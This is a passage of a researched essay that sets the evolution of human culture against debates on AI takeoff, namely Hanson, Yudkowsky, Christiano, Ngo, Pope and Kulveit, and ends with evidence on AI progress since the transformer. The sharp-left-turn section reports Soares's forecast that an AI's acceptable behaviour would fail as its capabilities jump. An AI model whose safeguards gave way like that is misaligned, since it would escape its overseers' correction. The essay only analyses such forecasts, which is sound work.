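If hominins had often lost the skill of making stone tools, there might be long gaps in the record. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for such gaps among 91 dated Oldowan sites in Africa. They found four visible gaps, the longest about 180,000 years, but their test showed that none was surprisingly long given the usual spacing between sites. They think social learning is the most likely reason for this continuity, but accept that hominins routinely losing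 and reinventing the skill could produce the same record. The test could hardly detect such losses, because the skill could disappear and return many times within 100,000 years.

Copying 2.6 million years ago is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak, and the evidence that it produced steady improvement at that date is weaker still. Chimpanzees learn difficult sequences of actions from skilled companions, so early hominins probably learned something from one another too, which would be enough to keep a simple craft going.

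### Brain growth and the wait for farming

Hominins made the first stone flakes before their brains began their main growth, and the number of steps in their toolmaking rose rapidly after most of that growth had happened. A skull from Bodo in Ethiopia, about 600,000 years old, held a brain of roughly 1,250 cubic centimetres, a little below modern size.

This order is a problem for the strong form of the copying account, which expects practices to accumulate without a major change in the brain, and it fits the better-minds theory more easily. But stone tools may be poor evidence of the culture that mattered most for brain growth. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that hominins could support larger brains because they learned to find and process richer foods, including by cooking. Key notes that *Homo erectus* had smaller teeth and probably a smaller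 gut than earlier hominins, as one would expect if tools or fire partly broke down food before it was eaten. Knowing where to dig for tubers would not have added any steps to making a stone flake, so the tools would not show it. Brains and culture could therefore have grown together for a million years before stone tools became complicated.

Paige also compared Neanderthals with *Homo sapiens* of the same period and found no clear difference in the complexity or variety of their stone tools. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestor already had whatever ability the tools required. If so, that ability existed for several hundred thousand years without leading to farming anywhere.

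*Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 290,000 years, or more than 11,000 generations, before farming appeared. The skull reached its modern rounded shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so brains may have changed in some ways during that time. Even after that change, farming took at least another 23,000 years to appear. Evidently, a brain that could learn to farm and the ability to copy accurately were not enough to produce farming.

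Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger proposed in 2001 that climate was the main obstacle to farming. The last ice age was dry, its climate changed sharply within a few lifetimes, and the air held less of the carbon dioxide that plants need. Within a few thousand years of its end, farming began independently in several parts of the world, including the Americas, which had little or no contact with the others. A shared external cause explains this timing better than a lucky invention or a new gene. Climate can't be the whole explanation, though, because another warm period about 125,000 years ago lasted for thousands of years and nobody is known to have farmed in it. People may not yet have accumulated enough knowledge of plants, or there may have been too few people.

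### Tasmania and the size of the population

Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) explains how numbers could matter. It uses the model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, so a skill lasts only if enough people try. Setting the average change to zero in the earlier formula gives the smallest number of learners, N*, that can maintain a skill:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

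As before, α is the typical shortfall in skill and β is the spread of results. A skill for which α is nine times β needs about 4,550 learners to survive, and one for which it is eleven times β needs about 33,600. A population of 4,000 would slowly lose both, but could keep simpler skills indefinitely. In this model, people lose a craft without becoming less intelligent or deciding to give it up.

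Tasmania seems to show that a small, isolated population can lose technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived it had perhaps 4,000 people. Henrich argues that the Tasmanians had lost bone tools, warm clothing, fishing gear and tools with handles. Their toolkit had about two dozen items, while Aboriginal people on the mainland, who belonged to a far larger network, had many more.

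Parts of this list have other possible explanations. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and other foods gave them more fat for the same effort. Some mainland tools may have spread only after the sea rose, so Tasmanians never had them. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanian toolkit was about as elaborate as their living conditions would lead one to expect. With only one island to study, it is hard to tell whether Tasmanians lost skills or sensibly changed their habits.

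In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the types of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Pacific island societies that shared much of their ancestry and lived from similar seas. Larger populations tended to have more types. In their data, Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 types of tool, Tonga had 17,500 people and 55 types, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 types. A population ten times as large tended to have a little less than twice as many types. The relationship holds even without Hawaii, which is far larger than the rest. There were exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people but only 19 types, fewer than the 22 on Tikopia, which had 1,500 people.

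In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected both the model and its use in archaeology. They objected that the model assumes that learners copy the most skilled person in the whole population, whereas children in many foraging societies learn mainly from their parents. If everyone learned only from a parent, a distant expert would be no help, and population size would matter much less. They also pointed out that the Pacific islanders were farmers. In studies of hunter-gatherers, Mark Collard, one of the critics, had found that the risk of food shortage predicted toolkit size better than population size did. Nobody has reliable population figures for most of the Stone Age.

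Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that Vaesen's team had misunderstood the work, and that many models without the disputed assumptions give similar predictions. The point about parents is less damaging if people later improve on what their parents taught them. Paige cites research in rural Fiji, where people tended to learn difficult, highly valued skills later in life, from older people who were good at them. However, the 2014 paper on nested toolmaking found that population mattered much less once the parts of a technology depended closely on one another.

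The critics' point about hunter-gatherers is harder to answer, though the number of people who speak a language or share a territory may be a poor measure of how many people each person learns from. Experiments avoid that problem. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to 16 people learn to draw an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net on a computer. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned and improved it more often, so population size can affect whether skills survive. But nobody knows whether populations were growing 600,000 years ago, when stone tools changed, so we can't conclude that population growth caused that change.

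### Growth with much the same brain

The past 12,000 years are a better test of what people can achieve without larger brains, if brain size stayed about the same. Some researchers think it fell. In 1988 Maciej Henneberg estimated that men's brains had shrunk by about 10 per cent since the early part of the present warm period. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 skulls and dated a sharp decrease to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people no longer needed such large brains once groups stored knowledge and divided it among their members, and they compared human societies with ant colonies.

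Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decrease. More than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 came from the period that mattered most. The data also combined skulls from places as different as England, China and Mali. DeSilva's team replied that brains had shrunk, and that the open questions were when and why. Smaller bodies could account for part of any decrease. The dispute makes little difference to explaining the growth of capability, because neither side thinks brains became larger.

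Hanson measured that growth in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He used estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce. For most of the past two million years this is really an estimate of population, on the assumption that people lived close to the minimum they needed. He found three main periods, or growth modes, in each of which production grew at a roughly steady rate:

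| Growth mode | Approximate time for production to double |
|---|---|
| Foraging | 225,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 6 to 15 years, depending on how he fitted the data |

Farming economies thus grew about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industrial economies at least 60 times as fast as farming ones.

The foraging figure is much less certain than it looks. If there were 10,000 people two million years ago and 4 million when farming began, the population doubled between eight and nine times, or about once every 230,000 years. A different starting number would give a different rate, and two end points can't show whether growth was steady in between. World product also leaves out a great deal. A better way of finding water in the Australian desert would barely register in a global total, however much it mattered to the people who used it.

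The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration without assuming separate modes. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he assumed that every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas. Better technology feeds more people, who produce still more ideas. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before.

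Kremer's long-run data show growth rates rising with population until the 1960s, when people in richer countries were choosing to have fewer children. The early part of the series fits this pattern only loosely. It puts the population at 125,000 a million years ago, a million 300,000 years ago, and 4 million about 12,000 years ago. If growth rates rose in proportion to population and the first three doublings took 700,000 years, the next two should have taken about 75,000, but in his figures they took nearly 290,000. The figures are little more than guesses. The older ones go back to the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 multiplied an assumed population density by the area people occupied. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues used modern DNA to argue that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Other geneticists dispute that result,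 and no method gives population figures from that time that could test Kremer's theory.

Kremer's second test needs only recent figures. When the ice melted, the sea separated several populations that then had little or no contact. By 1500 the largest region, Europe, Asia and Africa together, had almost five people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas had about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. His theory predicts this order, but there are only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

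Hanson's steps and Kremer's smoother curve have different implications for the future, but the early data are too poor to choose between them. Both include the same enormous acceleration after farming began, which is well established. The world has about 2,000 times as many people as it had 12,000 years ago, and they are much richer on average.

Genes kept changing during this time, but they can't explain how fast new practices spread. Japan built an industrial economy within about two generations of opening itself to foreign technology in the 1850s and 1860s, far too quickly for natural selection to have remade Japanese brains. *Debating Yudkowsky* notes that people who came late to farming and industry still made large gains. They already had the necessary ability and needed only to learn the practices.

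This is strong evidence that a species can become vastly more capable, and improve faster and faster, without a new kind of brain. But the conditions people lived in also changed. The population grew roughly 200-fold in the 11,000 or so years between the first farms and the first steam-powered factories. Hanson thinks people probably tried something like science many times before it took hold, but each attempt had too few people and too little communication to keep going.

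## What the account implies for AI: the competing arguments

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accept that human capability rose enormously with little change in brain architecture, but they make opposite forecasts for AI. Hanson credits the rise to accumulated knowledge, so he expects AI to improve through contributions from many people and firms. Yudkowsky credits a small difference in design between human and chimpanzee brains, and expects one AI project to reach a similar threshold and pull far ahead of all others.

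Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts they exchanged in 2008 and a transcript of their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. In 2011 they debated whether the first group to set this off would quickly control a much larger share of its new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, according to *Debating Yudkowsky*. Both use "architecture" for the general design of a mind, which is broader than the layers and connections of a neural network.

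### Hanson: many small contributions

Hanson's argument has four premises:

1. Humans overtook chimpanzees by accumulating culture, which needed no big advance in brain architecture.
2. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Innovations that help with a wide range of tasks are rarer, and usually need many smaller ones to support them.
3. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a single insight that greatly improves all of it should be very rare.
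4. AI's successes up to 2011 came mostly from cheaper computing and from combining many contributions.

He concludes that future AI's abilities will come mainly from its knowledge and computing power. A tiny team that found a better architecture would therefore be very unlikely to take over the world within weeks.

In 2008 Hanson illustrated the importance of small improvements with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to make better tools, in private, until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern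 software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

In a comment under his 2008 post *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky was shocked that Hanson would treat the computer mouse as comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex. He objected that a mouse does not alter its user's mind. An AI that improved its own way of thinking, he argued, could use that improvement to find the next one. Hanson replied that he saw no reason why AIs should build on their successes any faster than human teams of toolmakers do.

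Engelbart's failure is only one case, and it doesn't show what would happen if the tool and the toolmaker were the same thing. Hanson's evidence from AI was also thin. He cited the researcher Douglas Lenat, who had concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because knowing more makes learning faster. But Lenat's system, Cyc, contained a great deal of knowledge and still learned slowly. Hanson could only suggest that it needed more knowledge or had the wrong kind.

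### Yudkowsky: a small change in design

In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky used almost the same words as Tomasello. He said that "there simply has not been time" for major changes to brain architecture in the 5 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated, according to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. Tomasello had inferred that culture must have done most of the work. Yudkowsky inferred that small changes in design can be extremely powerful:

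1. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas, some of them larger in humans.
2. Chimpanzees nevertheless can't compete with people, or even help them, in any branch of science.
3. A small change in the design of a mind can therefore release a great deal of capability in many fields at once.

If such changes exist, AI researchers may find one too, and Yudkowsky expects the first project to do so to pull far ahead.

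Anatomists' findings support the claim about brain areas, since humans seem to have no major new parts. The comparison with chimpanzees is less secure because modern scientists have inherited a huge stock of culture. Yudkowsky raises this objection to his own argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long report on how quickly minds might improve themselves. People reached the Moon because they were clever, numerous and able to share what they learned. Crediting more of that achievement to numbers and sharing leaves less to credit to the brain's design. And if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, humans have already crossed it, so AI can't repeat that gain.

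His first answer is that communication isn't enough. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. He also suggests that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, while AIs might copy themselves by the thousand and pass on complete skills.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that starting to share thoughts may matter more than any later increase in sharing. A thousand minds that share 1 per cent of their thinking might outdo a hundred million that share nothing, but a thousand that share everything might not outdo a hundred million that share 1 per cent. He replies that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, which we would not expect if there were a single threshold. He accepts that humans have crossed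 some thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical" that none of the big ones remain.

That position is reasonable but weaker than his 2011 claim. If humans gained mainly by sharing knowledge, human history is a precedent for AIs that share knowledge better, but it is much weaker evidence about what a cleverer design would do for a single AI.

Yudkowsky's argument from brain size has a similar weakness. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would keep the saving and brains would shrink. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that better designs made extra brain tissue more valuable. By analogy, a better AI design could make extra computing power more valuable. But a growing stock of culture would also have made larger brains worthwhile, as in the simulation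 by Muthukrishna and colleagues, so brain growth doesn't show that design was the cause.

### Christiano: developers select for usefulness

The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a different explanation of the human case in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". His general case for a gradual takeoff, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, is that a worse version of something is easier to build, and a somewhat worse general AI would have almost as much impact. He therefore expects someone to build the worse version first, and the world to change before the better one arrives. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception.

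Humans look like another exception, because chimpanzees are close to us in design and nowhere near us in impact. Christiano thinks they are a poor guide to AI:

1. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
2. A process that steadily improves one trait can leave large, easy improvements in other traits unmade. When the pressure changes, those traits can improve very quickly.
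3. AI developers select for usefulness all the time.

He concludes that developers will adopt such improvements as soon as they become available, while their systems are still weak, so usefulness will rise more smoothly than it did in human evolution.

Boyd and Richerson's adaptive valley supports Christiano's view of evolution. A breeder who wanted a species with culture could have helped it across the valley while copiers were still rare, but natural selection could not. Christiano adds that selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know.

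Yudkowsky responded to the essay in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that evolution had not selected for usefulness, but argued that selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another had still produced brains that could design nuclear plants. Designs with such broad abilities therefore exist, whatever the reason evolution came across one, and AI developers might find one too. He called the rest of Christiano's case an argument from ignorance, because it shows that AI could develop differently but not that it will develop smoothly.

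He also argued that smooth changes in a design can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron sets off a reaction that releases more neutrons. If each leads on average to 0.999 new ones, then after 10,000 rounds only about one remains for every 22,000 at the start. If the average is 1.001, there are about 22,000 for every one. But crossing the threshold of one new neutron doesn't by itself make growth fast, because the speed also depends on how long each round takes. At 1.001, the number takes nearly 700 rounds to double. A reactor gets through those almost instantly because each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month, the same doubling would take more than half a century.

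Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast at research as they are. He said that expecting this only once AI can double its ability in ten seconds would be like expecting culture to overtake genetic evolution only once culture was infinitely fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory culture and genetic evolution had been equally fast. Archaeologists can't give a date, because stone toolmaking grew more complicated only over hundreds of thousands of years. The transition was therefore slow by the standards of a human life, but short compared with the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

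Christiano would call a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than the industrial growth that Hanson measured. Christiano also described AI doubling the pace of the whole field's research, then doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit within a year, though some physical limit would stop them.

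### Ngo: whether developers would notice

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, finds Christiano's argument plausible but thinks it depends on two doubtful claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. Ngo gives this a 50 per cent chance. By "simple" he means changes that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could have produced. The other claim, which he gives a 30 per cent chance, is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

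He then asked why no other species has culture as advanced as ours, and estimated how likely each of three answers was to be the most important:

- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful until a species has better general and social skills (40 per cent).
- They would be useful, but natural selection does not favour them directly (45 per cent).
- They are too complex for species with weaker general and social skills to acquire (15 per cent).

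Only the 45 per cent answer fits Christiano's argument well. Under the other answers, culture would have been useless or out of reach until other abilities improved, and could then have become valuable suddenly, so selecting for it from the start would not have made progress much smoother. Ngo's main evidence is that small gains in copying accuracy make chains of learners last much longer. One test would be to breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would presumably expect them to advance more steadily than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards doubting it.

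AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early versions. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. He also thinks an overlooked idea could become more powerful with time. If a better method multiplies what a developer gets from computing power, finding it ten years late, when computing is far more plentiful, will produce a bigger jump in capability.

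Developers may also be unable to select for exactly what they want, because they mostly choose a measure of success and let training find a system that scores well. If they train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills will carry over to other tasks, they could get abilities they did not plan for, much as evolution produced abilities it had not selected for.

One commenter on the essay used Ngo's figures to calculate that Christiano's argument has a 15 per cent chance of working (0.5 × 0.3), if it needs both claims to be true and the claims are independent. Ngo replied that he had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because the argument is several steps away from the main question and leaves out most of what matters. He also called his figures very rough.

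Another commenter had a better objection, which was that developers need not be especially good at selection as long as they select for the right thing. Even clumsy developers would see usefulness rise fairly steadily if they kept the more useful systems. Ngo notes one reason this might happen. A chimpanzee has to survive with the abilities it has, whereas people can make up for what an AI lacks, so an AI that does half a job well is already worth paying for. That is a good reason to expect early AI to be useful, but it doesn't rule out a later jump when AI no longer needs people to fill the gaps.

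### Pope: a bottleneck that AI training lacks

By 2022 the human precedent had become part of a more specific prediction called the sharp left turn, a sudden, broad jump in an AI system's capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, by Steven Byrnes, quotes the version by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. Soares expects some team's AI to begin applying what it has learned far beyond its training, and to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. The AI may need no training in its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He also expects that whatever had kept the AI's behaviour acceptable will fail at the same time.

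Pope answers that human capability jumped for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Before culture, what people learned died with them. Culture removed that bottleneck, which could happen only once. AI developers have no such bottleneck, because they put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training millions of small ones, deleting them all, and keeping only a slight change in design.

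Pope therefore concludes that human evolution provides no evidence that AI will make a similar jump. As *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* points out, he claims only that evolution supports neither side, not that it supports gradual progress.

Developers train each new model from scratch, so they discard much of the work that went into earlier ones. Pope argues that reusing this work would help but would not transform the rate of progress, because each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest one. If each uses four times as much, they used about a third. Researchers have also tried training in two levels, where an outer process improves an inner one that does the learning. One such method used 10 to 40 times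 as much computing on the inner level as on the outer one, and later work got about the same results with almost no inner-level computing.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time it contributes more than people do. AI systems could also gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects either process to cause a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a way of learning many times faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be narrower, since an AI that collects biological data mostly gets better at biology.

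Byrnes thinks this leaves out most of what makes progress possible. People have to come up with ideas and pass them on, but they also have to pick out the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. They can judge whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at judging. Choosing which experiments to run also takes this judgement, so we can't measure how far an AI has advanced by counting its experiments.

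When Byrnes wrote, he thought publicly available AI models could not yet build significantly on their own ideas. AI has since proved long-standing conjectures, though mathematics is unusual because software can check a proof, unlike a military strategy or a theory of ethics. Byrnes is right that Pope's account is incomplete. But good judgement could improve gradually, as it does in a student, so the need for it doesn't by itself make a sudden jump more likely.

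### Kulveit: a new kind of search

Pope's conclusion holds only if we know why human capability jumped, and Kulveit doesn't think we do. Many animals already passed on some of what they learned, so Kulveit suggests that humans instead began a second evolutionary search, over practices and ideas rather than genes. This search ran on many brains at once and continued when any one of them died. It found fire, symbolic language, and groups whose members specialise and trade.

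On this view, human culture may have started abruptly. Kulveit imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes a person 50 per cent fitter. A species there could be excellent at copying and gain nothing until somebody found the string. Symbolic language might have been a discovery like this. Modems similarly let telephone lines carry far more information without any change to the wires. If human culture began this way, AI systems could also be one discovery away from a large gain.

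Pope still thinks a jump in capability needs a large unused resource, like the learning that used to be lost when each generation died, and he sees nothing of comparable size in AI training that developers could easily exploit. Kulveit objected that the argument had become too vague to test, since the energy in firewood might also count as an unused resource.

Kulveit also gives an example of waste in AI. If someone explains a new idea to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the model does not retain it for the next conversation, whereas a person would remember it. If models kept what they learned from millions of conversations, they might improve much faster, and the change would resemble the one Pope says culture made in humans.

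It is unclear how much models would gain. Many users explain the same things, and some of their explanations are wrong, so a model would need to choose what to keep. The gap is also obvious, unlike a magic string. Christiano's argument suggests that developers will work on such a gap early and close it in stages, because each partial improvement makes their products more useful.

Kulveit shares Pope's doubts about forecasts that draw strong conclusions from evolution, and doesn't claim that human history shows AI capabilities will jump. They disagree about whether we understand that history well enough to disregard it.

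### Starting with human culture

Early humans had to build a culture before they could learn much from one, whereas AI systems begin with a large part of what people have written down. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* distinguishes a person's potential to learn from what that person can do after training. Prehistoric and modern people may have had similar potential, but modern people have learned to get much more done in a world full of tools. A new AI model gets the equivalent of this education in its first training run.

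The argument can support either forecast. If learning from human culture was the great one-time gain, AI has already had much of that gain, and Pope is right not to expect it again. But people may have been slow to develop some things, such as farming, partly because they first had to accumulate enough knowledge. An AI that learned much better than today's systems could start with the knowledge people have already written down, and it might gain in one training run what took people many generations.

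Which effect is larger depends on how much of the written record's value existing systems have already absorbed. The record also leaves out much of what craftsmen teach by showing, such as how hard to strike a stone. And it stops where human knowledge stops, so to go further, an AI would have to make its own discoveries, some of which would need slow experiments.

### What the forecasts depend on

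The implications for AI depend largely on whether it still has a bottleneck like the one culture removed. Pope looks for one in how developers use computing power during training, while Kulveit looks at what systems lose afterwards. *A lens on the sharp left turn* suggests looking at groups of AI systems that learn from one another without human checks. It accepts that current training is more like one long lifetime than billions of discarded ones, but takes up a story by Byrnes about a designer who sets up the first humans and then stays away for 100,000 years. The story illustrates how much a learning process can achieve when nobody supervises it. A group of AI systems that taught one another for months without human checks would resemble early humans more closely than a single training run does. Developers could look for a remaining bottleneck by letting such a group keep what it learns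 and seeing whether each gain makes the next one easier.

The forecasts also depend on what kind of small change can have large effects. In Yudkowsky's original argument, it is a change in how one mind thinks. In the copying account, it can be a slight rise in the number of new experts each expert produces, from just under one to just over one. The evidence from human evolution is better for the second kind, which could happen in AI without any new architecture, through better memory or more systems working together.

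Finally, a gain may spread to everyone or stay with whoever makes it first. Hanson argued in the comments on *Surprised by Brains* that chimpanzees could not share in the human advance because genes rarely cross between species. People can copy one another, so later innovations have spread more widely. He thinks the first form of life eliminated all its rivals, while farming and industry were much less one-sided because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs traded improvements, a human could not install a better algorithm in her own brain. Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs.

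Both could be right, since several AI developers might keep pace with one another while people without AI fell behind all of them. Developers also have some choice over how much leaks. In 2011 Yudkowsky told the audience that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. A training method is hard to keep secret for long, since researchers change jobs and rivals can work backwards from results. Computing power does not leak, so when a new idea needs a great deal of it, a developer may keep its lead even after everyone knows the idea.

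## How much AI has improved without new architectures

Hanson expected AI to improve through more computing power and knowledge, while Yudkowsky expected it to improve through better designs for a mind. The record since 2017 is a good test of these views, because nearly all leading language models have used versions of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published that year.

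### What has changed in the transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Before 2017, many of the best models were LSTMs, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer instead lets each token draw information directly from others, in a step called attention, then processes each token separately. It repeats these two steps through dozens of layers.

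Current models still work this way, but developers have changed how the network represents word order and keeps its numbers in a stable range. Many models also use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) but uses only 37 billion for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with a kind that needs less computation because it keeps a running summary, as an LSTM does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their designs, so their newest models may have changed more.

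Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much such changes save. If a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the computing power, its efficiency gain is 10. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and retrained it, and most turned out to be worth less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy level of prediction and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending these trends to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023 gave the following gains over an LSTM:

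| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains multiply, to about 3,400, so the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

These results suggest that one new architecture mattered enormously and later changes to it mattered little. But Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to roughly 100,000 times the computing power of the largest LSTM runs, so a small error in the slope would change the 352 figure considerably. They also did not test the effect of better data, and their analysis stopped at 2023.

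The apparent rate of progress depends on the starting point. Suppose developers add a mixture of experts to their transformers, which doubles efficiency at every scale, and keep building larger models. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency seems to rise by 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but measured against an ordinary transformer, it doubles once and then stays the same. A high rate of "algorithmic progress" may therefore come from building larger models, without any new ideas.

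### Computing power, data and training

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. It attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to computing power. In its data, the computing power used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient.

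The 5,000-fold increase looks too large because the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 as the top model, although the stronger GPT-4 already existed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that computing power for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 25-fold in two years. If computing power grew 25-fold and methods improved 7.5-fold, computing power would account for about 60 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. It would still be the largest cause, but much less dominant than a 5,000-fold increase would make it.

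Data seems to have mattered more than model design in the one experiment that varied both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes, which include training settings as well as architecture, made it 3.7 times as efficient. In terms of the copying account, the models gained most from a better choice of what to copy. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 people were filtering text from the whole web, sometimes with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

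Patel and Han warn against dismissing work on model design. Much of it made large models possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure. Large models may also need less careful filtering of their training text, because they have room to learn from mediocre text along with the good.

Estimates of how fast software improves overall vary widely. Three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a five- to eightfold yearly reduction for Meta's LLaMA models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction, but for matching abilities that some model already has, which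 is easier than reaching new ones.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold a year as its best guess for how fast efficiency improves, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the differences in their designs seem far too small to explain that. The essay attributes the gain mainly to better data, and also to changes, like the transformer, that become more valuable at larger scale. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to only 44 over six years, or less than twofold a year, which is well short of the essay's best guess.

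These studies mostly leave out what happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Developers measure pretraining by its loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining.

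This is the clearest evidence that AI can become much more capable without a new architecture, though o3 also uses more computing power on each answer because it reasons at length first. It fits the copying account less well, because only pretraining resembles cultural learning, with the model learning from what people have written, while reinforcement learning is trial and error. The combination is closer to Enquist's critical learners, who copy first and then improve on what they copied.

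### How fast AI is improving now

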